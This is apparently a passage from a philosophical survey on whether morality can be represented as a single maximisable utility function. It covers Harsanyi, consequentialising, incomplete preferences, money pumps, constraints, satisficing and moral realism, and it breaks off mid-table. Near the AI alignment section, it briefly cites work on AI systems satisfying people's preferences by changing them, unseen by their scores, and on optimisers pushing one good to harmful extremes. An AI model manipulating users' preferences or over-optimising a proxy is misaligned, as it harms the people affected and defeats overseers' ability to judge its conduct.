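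Another response is that a half chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 10 and a half chance of one is worth 6, the toss provides 12 in total and the outright gift provides 10. The planner can then favour the toss and still add up what each person gets. But the patients' own rankings now violate expected utility theory, so this response keeps Harsanyi's sum but gives up one of his premises.

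### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's conclusion is not really utilitarianism, because utilitarians add up well-being and the numbers in the theorem only represent how each person ranks prospects. Sen complained that the result contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2018).

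Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Total well-being is 10 whether two people have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has none. But total utility is 2√5 (about 4.47) in the equal case and √10 (about 3.16) in the unequal one, so adding up utilities favours equality. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

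Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but argue that the theorem is still important. With the same square-root function, 5 units for certain have a utility of about 2.24, while a coin toss between 10 units and none has an expected utility of only 1.58. The function therefore favours safety for each person as well as equality between people. Anyone who accepts the premises and impartiality must be as averse to inequality as to risk. Reaching utilitarianism requires the further premise that risk does not matter in itself, so that a coin toss that would either double your well-being or reduce it to zero is as good for you as keeping what you have. Broome finds this implausible at first sight.

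Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being had a scale of its own before decision theory. We can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Greaves suggests that calling one gain in well-being twice another was similarly ambiguous. If so, Harsanyi could define the phrase using people's utilities, and there was no other quantity he should have been adding up.

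Greaves grants that the critics would be right if "well-being" already referred to a different scale, and she concludes only tentatively that it did not. A hedonist who thinks that pleasures come in definite amounts has some reason to resist that conclusion. But this dispute is about which quantity is maximised, and both sides can agree that there is one.

### Turning duties into rankings

Harsanyi's argument leads towards utilitarianism, but a moral theory can be written as maximising something without being anything like utilitarianism. To "consequentialise" a theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts the theory permits are exactly the ones with the best outcomes. The philosopher James Dreier does this by including in an act's consequences whatever the theory treats as relevant to the act. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad feature of the world.

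That is not enough to reproduce an ordinary duty to keep promises. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise only by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a ranking that counts everyone's promises, Abe should break his. Most people think he should keep it. Dreier, Douglas Portmore and others therefore let the ranking depend on who is acting, so that Abe's ranking gives special weight to promises he breaks himself.

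The ranking may also have to depend on the time. Suppose Abe will break two promises next week unless he breaks one today. If he should still keep today's promise, his ranking has to focus on what he does now. The table shows what he should do under each ranking. It gives the number of relevant broken promises if he keeps today's promise, then the number if he breaks it.

| What the ranking counts | To stop Bert and Carl breaking one each | To stop himself breaking two next week |
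|---|---|---|
| All broken promises | Break it (2, 1) | Break it (2, 1) |
| Promises that Abe breaks | Keep it (0, 1) | Break it (2, 1) |
| Promises that Abe breaks today | Keep it (0, 1) | Keep it (0, 1) |

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how an absolute ban on lying can likewise be rewritten as a rule that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

### Theories that resist

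Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialised. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if its outcome ranks at least as high as that of every alternative. He then proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
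- No dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice where x is available.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. If Abe and Bert could each choose between a world where only Abe breaks a promise and a world where only Bert does, they ought to choose differently. Defenders of relative rankings can reply that everyone still has a common aim, just as all runners in a race aim to win. Brown answers that a common ranking would have to compare one world from Abe's position with another from Bert's, and that no verdict about what to do depends on those comparisons. Many rankings would therefore fit the theory equally well. He concludes that such theories give each person something different to maximise. Abe and Bert could both follow the same morality perfectly and still work against each other, so there would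 be no single quantity for them both to promote.

If a theory absolutely forbids breaking promises, someone who has promised to spend the same evening in two places faces a dilemma, because everything he can do is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options, without cycles, always has at least one at the top, which a maximising theory would permit. Martin Peterson has suggested using a cyclical ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A, so that every option is outranked by another. But no utility function can represent a cyclical ranking, so the theory could still be called consequentialist but would no longer maximise anything. Dreier prefers to say that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway.

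Brown illustrates dominance with a theory on which an option is right if it provides at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options provide 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the threshold falls to 80, so the options with 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking gives these results, because the first choice requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to rank equally. One could redescribe the option with 80 units to include the alternatives, as Maurice did with staying at home, but Brown objects that this again leaves no unique ranking.

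Brown makes it easy in most respects to consequentialise a moral theory, because he requires only that the new version give the same verdicts as the original and lets "the good" mean whatever agents ought to maximise. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) also requires the new version to be a substantive form of consequentialism, and argues that even standard versions of Kantian and Aristotelian ethics then cannot be consequentialised.

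### Whether the ranking explains anything

Even when consequentialising succeeds, the ranking may explain nothing. A theorist can always try to construct it by placing the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden ones. But the theorist must already know which acts are wrong to do this, so the ranking cannot be the reason they are wrong. Nor can it help correct a mistaken verdict. Sidgwick's maximand, happiness, could help correct one, because people can form some idea of how much happiness an act will produce before deciding whether it is right.

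Ross made a similar objection in 1939. He thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, not the other way round. Other theories can be rewritten in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by stipulating that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises happiness, but few people would take this as evidence that utilitarians are Kantians.

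Dreier accepts that the ranking adds nothing. He thinks a duty-based theory and its consequentialist counterpart are two notations for one view, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the difference between them is unimportant. Portmore, by contrast, holds that what we ought to do depends on which outcomes we ought to prefer, and that Abe has an independent reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise, which is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

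Christopher Howard tests this with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that if killing the sixth is wrong, it must be because of that person's value, not because you should prefer to avoid killing someone yourself. Consequentialisers can reply that the victim's value makes this preference appropriate, and that the preference makes the killing wrong. This reply is consistent, but it makes the ranking of outcomes an intermediate step. Someone who accepts that we owe the victim respect could infer directly that killing him is wrong.

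A ranking can be useful even if it explains nothing. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own duty-based theory to apply decision theory to it when agents are uncertain about the facts. This is harder for absolute prohibitions. If a lie has infinite disvalue, an act with a 1% chance of involving a lie has the same expected value as one with a 99% chance, minus infinity. The ranking also violates continuity, because no gamble that might involve a lie is better than certain honesty, however large the prize. Ranking acts first by their probability of involving a lie would avoid the tie, but then the smallest reduction in that probability would outweigh every other good. Giving lies a large but finite disvalue avoids both results, but makes a lie right whenever enough good depends on it.

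## Arguments that morality has no single target

A utility function requires a complete ranking of options, and many people doubt that one exists. The economist Robert Aumann, who did much to develop utility theory, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of its axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). He found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Other critics accept that outcomes can be ranked, but deny that the right act is always the one that leads to the top-ranked outcome.

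### Small improvements

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) considers a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Suppose Clara faces this choice and, after careful thought, finds neither career better. She might conclude that they are equally good. But then an extra $1,000 a year for lawyers should make law the better career, as a gram tips a balanced scale, and it does not seem to. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument:

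1. Law is not better than music, and music is not better than law.
2. Law with an extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with an extra $1,000 is not better than music.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that law and music are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better. No utility function can represent this, because if two numbers are not equal, one is greater.

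Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. He thought that in such cases reasons make both options eligible and leave the choice to the person. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that the options can be comparable without being better, worse or equal, through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She also supports this with the chaining argument. Applied to Clara, it uses a series of musical careers that starts with the good one and gets very slightly worse at each step, ending with that of a terrible clarinettist. Law is clearly better than that last career, so the two are comparable. If so small a difference can never make comparable things incomparable, law is also comparable to every earlier career in the series, including the good one.

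Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, suspects that this argument is a sorites, like the argument that because removing one grain never destroys a heap, a single grain must be a heap. The dispute hardly matters to someone looking for a quantity to maximise, because numbers can only represent one career as higher than, lower than or level with another, so they can represent neither parity nor incomparability.

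A more promising reply to the small-improvement argument is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. It may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that law with the extra $1,000 is better than music. Premise 3 would then be doubtful, and every way of making "better" precise could still give a complete ranking. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she thinks hard choices differ from borderline cases. Once we stipulate that a man with thinning hair counts as bald, there is nothing left to find out, whereas Clara would still wonder which career to choose even if she stipulated that law counts as better.

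This is a good reason to think that the dispute is about more than the meaning of a word. But even if the vagueness reply is right, there is still no single function to maximise, since each way of making "better" precise has its own utility function. A common way to represent an incomplete ranking uses a similar family of functions, and treats one option as at least as good as another only if every function ranks it at least as high.

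Premise 4 follows from transitivity, which a utility function also needs, so anyone who rejects it to insist that law and music are equally good must give up the utility function too. None of this makes Clara's choice irrational. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out when such arguments reveal incompleteness, and concludes that they need not show any problem for rational choice.

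### Money pumps

If incomplete preferences led people to throw away things they value, that would be a reason to think such preferences irrational. Suppose Clara has been offered a law job with a $1,000 bonus. Someone lets her swap it for the music job, and then lets her swap that for the law job without the bonus. She has no preference between the options in either swap, so she might accept both. She would then have lost $1,000 for nothing, and this could happen even if she knew about both swaps from the start.

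Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this pump "non-forcing" because Clara could equally well refuse a swap. He therefore constructs one that he thinks would force her to lose money. In this version, she starts with an offer in law with a $2,000 bonus and knows she will receive up to four further offers. None of the sums is large enough to give her a preference between law and music.

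| Offer | If Clara accepts | If Clara refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Law with a $1,000 bonus | She receives the second offer |
| Second | Law with no bonus | She receives the third offer |
| Third | Music with a $1,000 grant | She receives the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Music with no grant | She keeps law with a $2,000 bonus |

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the fourth and last offer, where Clara might choose either option. If she refuses the third offer, she could therefore end up in music with no grant, and could not end up with anything she prefers to music with a grant, so she should accept it as a precaution. At the second offer, she is then in effect choosing between law with no bonus and music with a grant, and might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she could therefore lose the remaining $1,000 bonus, and could not end up with anything she prefers to what she would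 get by accepting. So she accepts it, although she could have kept $2,000 by refusing every offer.

The argument depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which implies that Clara should consider only what she can still get, not what she has already turned down. Elliott Thornley rejects this in *There are no coherence theorems*. He suggests a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you turned down earlier. If Clara has refused music with a grant, she will not accept music without one, so she can safely refuse the third offer. For the same reason, she can safely refuse the first. She ends up either in music with a grant or in law with $2,000, and could not have had anything she prefers to either. Thornley shows that following this policy never requires someone to act against a preference, provided they know what offers are coming, can reason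 backwards and have transitive strict preferences.

Gustafsson replies that Clara would have no reason to follow the policy when the time came. Once the bonus is gone, it is a sunk cost, and none of her remaining options is better than law without the bonus. This may show that her preferences don't require the policy, but they don't count against it either. Since she has no preference between music and law without the bonus, she gives up nothing by letting her earlier choices decide between them.

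Not every policy would protect her. If she starts with law without a bonus and trades only for things she strictly prefers, she will refuse to swap it for music, even if she knows she could then swap music for law with a bonus. Thornley makes this point in a comment on *Why not subagents*. But *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a rule much like his works in general, even under uncertainty. An agent who rules out any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage will never foreseeably leave herself worse off.

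One critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that such an agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if her preferences were complete. The reply is that she might pick differently if she faced the same choice again. Clara's single choice of a career in music, for example, does not show that she ranked music above law.

Uncertainty creates a problem for incomplete preferences even without a series of trades. Suppose a coin toss has put a law contract in one envelope and a music contract in the other, and someone adds $1,000 to the left envelope. The left envelope offers the same chances as the right one plus $1,000, so Clara seems to have a good reason to take it. But she also knows that if she could see inside, she would have no preference between the envelopes, whichever way the coin had landed. Caspar Hare devised this kind of puzzle. In *Of marbles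 and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) presents a new puzzle about uncertainty and incomplete preferences and asks whether it shows that rational preferences must be complete.

Even if a rational person's preferences must be complete, the ranking of options by goodness might not be. Clara could complete her preferences by coming to prefer music, but this would not make music the better career. To infer a complete ranking of goodness from complete preferences, we must also assume that a rational person prefers one option to another only if it is better.

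### Rights and the prevention of wrongs

A complete ranking of outcomes would still not show that people may do whatever leads to the best one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines officials who could punish an innocent man to pacify a mob that would otherwise violate the rights of many others. If the goal were to minimise violations of rights, they should punish him. Nozick called this goal a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it because he thought rights are side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. He argued that each person has a separate life and is not a resource for others. On this view, the innocent man is not part of some larger being whose gain could make up for his loss.

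A theory with side constraints can still have something to maximise. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) objects that the maximising view ignores constraints on how we may promote value. This leaves open that we should maximise value, G, using only acts in a permitted set, P. G alone would then not determine which acts are right, because something else determines P.

Samuel Scheffler finds such constraints puzzling. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), he traces the puzzle to a common idea about rationality. If violating someone's rights is morally objectionable, fewer violations seem preferable to more, and it seems rational to choose fewer when everything else is equal. But a constraint forbids you to violate one person's rights even to prevent five similar violations. Pointing out how terrible it is to treat the one person like that does not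 resolve the puzzle, because the other five would suffer the same treatment.

Some defenders of constraints appeal to the moral status of everyone involved. If officials may punish an innocent man whenever this prevents enough other wrongs, then no one has a status that forbids others to use them in this way. If officials may not do this, everyone has that status, including the mob's victims, even though the mob ignores it. This explains why a constraint need not put the one man's interests above those of the others. But it does not fully answer Scheffler, who can ask why respecting this status should mean refusing to prevent more violations of it.

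Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting honesty means doing whatever leads to the most honesty in the world, while honouring it means being honest yourself, even if this leads to less honesty overall. A manager who lies to his staff to frighten them into being honest may be promoting honesty, but he is not honouring it. A defender of rights should reject the premise that the right response to a value is always to promote it. If the right response to people's rights is to honour them, we can object to every violation without concluding that we should do whatever minimises the total.

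Pettit is a consequentialist. He argues that his opponents accept that people should promote some values, so they need two kinds of response where he needs only one. This simplicity is some reason to prefer his theory, but only if both theories can explain what needs explaining. Someone who is sure that the officials should not punish the innocent man may reasonably think a second kind of response is worth the added complexity.

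### Foot on good states of affairs

Philippa Foot, whose later work based goodness on the human life form, thought that consequentialists go wrong before the question of constraints arises. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, Foot (1985) objects to the idea that makes consequentialism so compelling, which is that choosing the worse of two states of affairs is always wrong. She doubts the underlying assumption that we can call a state of affairs better, from a moral point of view, without relying on any particular virtue.

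Foot accepts that a benevolent person can rank some outcomes because, in words that Scheffler quotes, "the proper end of benevolence is the good of others". If a rescuer can save either a larger or a smaller number of people, and nothing else is at stake, a benevolent rescuer would prefer to save the larger number. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may aim at. When the only way to save the larger number is to kill someone, Foot denies that there is a morally better outcome that justice requires us to give up. The phrase "better state of affairs" got its meaning from benevolence, which does not require anyone to commit murder. Voorhoeve describes her project as bringing such phrases back from abstract moral evaluation to their everyday use in describing what a benevolent person should want.

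Foot's argument explains why constraints do not feel like a sacrifice of something more important. However, people seem to rank outcomes even when nobody's virtue is involved. An earthquake on an empty island is better than one that destroys a city, even if nobody could have influenced either. Foot could answer that the island earthquake is what a benevolent person would hope for. That answer works less well if a benevolent person would also hope that five strangers survive rather than one, even when she would refuse to kill the one to save them. She would then be ranking outcomes even where it is forbidden to bring about the better one, and Foot would still have to explain why she should not act on that ranking.

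Scheffler argues that his puzzle survives even if Foot is right about the best state of affairs. The puzzle requires only that violations of a constraint are objectionable and that one could prevent several by committing one, not that everything that could happen can be ranked. Foot's objection is therefore stronger against the idea of an overall best future than against Scheffler's puzzle. If "better" makes sense only within the concerns of a virtue, Moorhouse and MacAskill's question about how close a future comes to the best feasible one may have no answer beyond how well that future serves the good of others.

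### Doing enough

Maximising theories are also very demanding. They imply that you act wrongly whenever you could have done slightly more good, however much you have already done. Michael Slote suggested that an act can be right if its results are good enough, a view called satisficing. For example, he thought a hotel manager does nothing wrong by giving a stranded family the first suitable cabin he thinks of, without searching the whole list for the best one.

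A maximiser can say that the manager was saving time he could use to do more good elsewhere, but Slote claims that he would have acted well even if he had no better use for the time. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of satisficing he considers permits people to deliberately prevent good outcomes. Suppose that saving eight people counts as good enough, and a lifeboat is about to rescue ten. If you push two away from the boat, eight survive, so the theory implies that you did nothing wrong.

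A satisficer wants to excuse people who would find it hard to do more good, but not those who make an effort to do less. She could require everyone to do as much good as they can with a reasonable amount of effort. Pushing people away from a lifeboat takes effort and does harm, so it is wrong on this version. But this version is still a form of maximising, with a limit on effort. Bradley argues that views that take account of personal sacrifice do not escape his objection either.

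Satisficing with a fixed threshold is also easy to represent as maximising. In the lifeboat example, each outcome can score the number of people saved, up to a limit of eight. Saving eight, nine or ten people then has the same score, and an act is right exactly when no alternative scores higher. If only six people can be saved, the theory requires saving all six. The representation is accurate, but it treats saving ten as no better than saving eight, which satisficers do not believe. This method does not work for Brown's 80% threshold, which changes with the options.

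Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, thinks consequentialists should stop looking for a threshold between right and wrong. The amount of good an act does is a matter of degree, so he sees no reason for a sharp line. Suppose a theory says that you must give $1,000 to charity. Giving $999 is then wrong and giving $1,000 is right, although the last dollar does no more good than the one before it. *The Scalar Approach to Consequentialism* applies the same reasoning to maximising, which puts the threshold at the best available act. On the scalar view, some acts are better than others, and the more good an act does, the stronger our reason to do it, but at the fundamental level there are no further facts about which acts are right.

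Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that Norcross has not shown that every threshold must be arbitrary, only that consequentialists do not care about permissibility. Someone who does care about it can take this as a reason to reject consequentialism. *Should Utilitarianism Be Scalar?* (2013) adds that if facts about what is better give people reasons to act, it is hard to deny that people also have duties. If you have overwhelming reason to pull a child out of a pond and no reason not to, many people would say that this is enough to give you a duty to do it.

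Norcross treats value as a quantity but drops the requirement to make it as large as possible. His view therefore rejects optimisability, but it does not support those who object to quantifying value. His advice to someone who wants to know how to do better is much the same as Sidgwick's.

### Beyond preference maximisation

Several of these arguments appear in a dispute about what AI systems should aim at. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach, which consists of four claims. The first two are that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. The other two are that an AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that one aligned with many people should do the same for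 their combined preferences.

They first criticise the common practice of inferring a utility function from people's choices. A standard model assumes that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U is utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Suppose Clara chooses law over music half the time, whether or not law comes with a bonus. Fitting the model to these choices gives law, music and law with a bonus the same utility. The model then predicts that she will turn down a free bonus half the time, but in fact she would always take it.

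Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and from values such as beauty, health and honesty, and a ranking does not record those reasons. They propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. The second stage can leave some options unranked.

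They conclude from these arguments that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Different systems could then have different standards, and no system would try to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a much stronger case against preferences than against maximising in general. Sidgwick also denied that the good is whatever people happen to prefer, but he still thought there was something to maximise. A utility function can also be useful without capturing someone's preferences exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions can be approximations and that being compact makes them practical. They describe their paper as a broad critical review that does not try to prove any one thesis decisively.

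Later work has extended these criticisms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply training data usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the answers are incomparable, so a perfectly rational person can appear to make mistakes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) emphasises that interacting with an AI system can change what people want. Like Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, a system could then satisfy people's preferences by changing them, and nobody could tell from its score whether it had done this or respected the person. This problem would remain even if everyone's preferences were complete, because it concerns which preferences should count.

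### Representation, explanation and deliberation

Incomparability is the most serious objection to representing morality with a single utility function, because no such function fits a ranking in which some options cannot be compared. Constraints are a less serious objection, since a ranking relative to each agent and time can reproduce many of them. But the reason not to punish the innocent man seems to lie in his rights rather than in how anyone ranks the outcomes. Constraints therefore count mainly against the claim that acts are right because they maximise something. Foot's objection also counts mainly against that claim, since a ranking of outcomes cannot explain the virtues if it gets its meaning from them.

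Satisficing and scalar views accept that the amount of good can explain why one act is better than another, but deny that an act must produce the most good to be right. A maximiser can agree that Slote's hotel manager should stop searching, and that Clara should stop trying to score her two careers and just pick one. But the maximiser cannot accept that the careers might still have no score if Clara had unlimited time and perfect information.

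## What moral realists can say about the three claims

Moral realism, the view that facts about value exist independently of anyone's attitudes, does not by itself imply that there is a fact about which of Clara's careers is better, as there is about which of two mountains is higher. It also does not imply that facts about value are simple, like the laws of physics, or that they apply to every thinking being, though one might expect all of this to follow.

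Sidgwick and Ross agreed that moral truths are objective, but Sidgwick offered a single principle and Ross a list of duties. Comparing morality to mathematics does not settle which view is more likely to be right, because not all mathematical truths are simple. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number as the probability that a program, chosen by tossing a coin for each bit, will eventually stop. The definition takes one line, but no program much shorter than n bits can output the number's first n binary digits. Moral truths could be as objective as those digits and as hard to compress.

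Realism also does not imply that every being shares our values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have on reflection. She points out that a realist can still think Hitler's depravity depended on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. For the realist, his depravity does not depend on what anyone thinks of those attitudes. In the same way, what is good for humans could depend on human needs in every detail and still be objective, and a Martian could know all about it without having any use for the knowledge.

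Derek Parfit, a moral realist, thought that many comparisons of value are imprecise, so there may be no fact about which option is best. On his view, it could be objectively true that neither of Clara's careers is better than the other and that they are not equally good.

Realism changes what counts as evidence about value. The evolutionary explanation of our many drives supports the claim that human wants are complex. It supports the same claim about value as realists understand it only if our wants are a guide to that value.

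### Reasons that a paperclip maximiser might miss

Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that facts can give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. Suppose a woman knows that she will be in agony next year unless she acts now, but even after thinking carefully, she has no desire to avoid it. If all reasons come from desires, she may have no reason to act. Parfit thought she obviously has one, and that no definition in non-normative terms captures what "reason" means here.

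On this view, the agony a paperclip factory would cause is a reason against building it, whether or not the builder cares. A paperclip maximiser might make no mistake about steel or energy and still miss this reason, much as someone can read a warning aloud in a language they don't understand without realising it is a warning.

But reasons may not apply to beings that are unable to recognise them. A flood has no reason to spare a village, and most people would say the same of a crocodile. If the maximiser can only search for plans that yield more paperclips, it may be more like the crocodile. A realist could then say that the villagers' deaths are bad whoever causes them, but that the machine has no reason to spare them. The badness of suffering can therefore be universal even if not every being has a duty to prevent it.

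David Enoch, another non-naturalist, has an argument that would apply to more minds. As Worsnip explains, Enoch starts from the idea that we are justified in believing in things that are indispensable for explanation, such as electrons, and argues that we are also justified in believing in normative truths because they are indispensable for deliberation. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, explain that this relies on a contrast between deliberating and picking. Someone deciding whether to leave her job is trying to discover what makes most sense, and so assumes that there is an answer to discover, whereas a shopper picking one of several identical tins is not looking for a right answer. If Enoch is right, any alien that deliberates also assumes that there is an answer to discover.

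Björnsson and Francén Olinder ask why an agent could not instead deliberate about which option meets some non-normative condition. A paperclip maximiser seems to do this. The answer to "Which plan yields the most paperclips?" is an ordinary fact, and the machine can get it wrong. If Enoch replied that this is not deliberation in his sense, his argument would not apply to the machine, and he would have to show that humans cannot make decisions in the same way.

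### Whether this is only a verdict in our own terms

The maximiser could reply, like one of Yudkowsky's pebblesorters, that it has a "reason" to spare the villagers only in the human sense of the word, and that by its standard the humans are the ones missing something. Parfit and Enoch deny that "reason" names a human standard. They would say that agony really matters and paperclips do not, even though the maximiser is right about which acts produce paperclips.

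Enoch argues that moral disagreements are not clashes of preference, because the two call for different responses. If two friends want to spend an evening together, and one prefers tennis and the other a film, they should toss a coin or take turns rather than insist. But suppose two researchers disagree about an experiment because the cheaper method makes animals suffer and only one of them thinks this matters. The one who objects does not have to toss a coin. She is more like someone who knows which wire will defuse a bomb while her colleague wants to cut the wrong one. If moral disagreements were clashes of preference, fairness might require humans to give the maximiser a share of the galaxy to turn into paperclips.

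Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply that people who reject realism can explain the difference too. Judging that an act is right already involves judging that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences, so a person who stands by that judgement is not favouring her own preferences merely because they are hers. This seems correct, and it means that one can refuse the maximiser's offer of a coin toss without being a realist.

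Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, responds to a 2025 book in which Timothy Williamson argues that normative talk often expresses mind-independent truths and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks that such knowledge cannot settle what to do. He holds that whatever property "ought" refers to, there is another, which he calls "ought-Twin" after Moral Twin Earth. It might be that we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-Twin not to. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on.

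A realist might reply that "ought" marks a deeper division in reality than "ought-Twin" does. Clarke-Doane borrows an answer from Matti Eklund, in which two communities' words for "tasty" apply to different foods, and one community happens to like exactly the foods that contain a certain chemical element. That community's word marks the deeper division, but nobody would conclude that the community has better taste. If "deeper" is a normative word, it also has a twin. The realist might instead insist that knowing what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that "settling" either refers to a further fact, which has its own twin, or expresses a commitment, which is not a fact.

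Clarke-Doane is right that no fact makes the decision for us. Many realists never claimed that one did, since externalists already accept that an agent can know what is right and do something else. They claim only that such an agent makes a mistake. The maximiser can answer that it makes no "mistake-Twin", meaning no mistake by its own alternative standard, and realists have no neutral way to show that mistakes are worse than mistakes-Twin. But Clarke-Doane applies his argument to every kind of "ought", including what we ought to believe, so it threatens science as much as ethics. Realists can reasonably answer that they never needed to persuade every possible mind, just as they can about minds that reject modus ponens.

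### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Naturalist realists have less to explain, because they need not say that the maximiser is missing anything. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) argues that goodness is a natural property that we can investigate much as scientists investigate other things. He compares it to health. Good digestion, strength and sound sleep tend to occur together, partly because each supports the others and partly because the same bodily processes maintain them all. Boyd calls such a group of features a homeostatic property cluster. We learn what belongs in the cluster from medical research, not from reflecting on the word "healthy". There are borderline cases, and only a highly artificial definition would remove them.

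Boyd's account of goodness begins with human needs. Some are physical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, and intellectual and artistic expression. Satisfying one need in moderation tends to help satisfy the others. Social arrangements such as democracy, education and even rules of courtesy also help people satisfy these needs together. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it helps satisfy these needs or sustains whatever keeps them in balance. Boyd compares this to designing a car. Economy, performance and comfort conflict if the designer pushes any of them too far, but a good design combines them, and better engineering allows more of each.

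If this realist theory is true, we should expect value to be complex. "Whatever meets human needs and keeps them in balance" is a short phrase, but, as with "what humans want", we have to study people to find out what it includes.

On this account, what is good depends on human nature but not on what people believe is good. Boyd thinks people learned from the first democracies how wrong slavery was, which means it was already wrong when most people accepted it. He also allows that a non-human thinker could understand human goodness without caring about it. He suggests that people who don't care about morality usually understand it less well, because the sympathy that makes us care about others also lets us see how they are faring. But an alien could work out how people are faring from a theory of human psychology, as some con artists perhaps do.

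Boyd is a consequentialist, but his theory does not supply an exact quantity to maximise. Where the cluster of goods has no sharp boundary, some moral questions have no answer. He uses this to explain why the main moral theories agree about most real cases and disagree about cases philosophers invent. In real life the goods occur together, so a theory that gives extra weight to one of them still recommends much the same acts.

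A powerful optimiser could therefore do a lot of damage with slightly wrong weights. It could break the connections that had made the weights unimportant by pushing one good far beyond its usual range. This would be a case of extremal Goodhart, and there might be no fact about exactly how good the result was.

Boyd admits that his defence of realism depends on optimistic empirical assumptions about the unity of human goods. If human goods mostly compete with one another, there may be no cluster for "good" to refer to. He also needs a theory of reference on which "good" refers to whatever regulates its use, the kind of theory that Moral Twin Earth challenges.

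### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. People almost everywhere think they have a reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite views would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young, and so left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than fully formed moral judgements, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a favour calls for one in return, and that our reflective judgements grew out of these. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that killing a rival's offspring was called for, and females might not hold it against them. She presents the biology as speculation and argues about what would follow if it is roughly right.

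A realist has to say how this influence is related to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, Street argues, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Since there are so many possible sets of values, most of our moral beliefs would probably be false.

One might reply that people can correct for the influence of natural selection on their values, because they reflect on those values and reject some of them. Street answers that reflection means testing some evaluative judgements against others. If selection distorted nearly all the judgements we started with, the ones we use for testing are distorted too.

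The other option is that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival adaptive link account, value judgements helped our ancestors simply by prompting useful responses to their circumstances, as a reflex makes a hand withdraw from a hot surface.

| What needs explaining | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
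|---|---|---|
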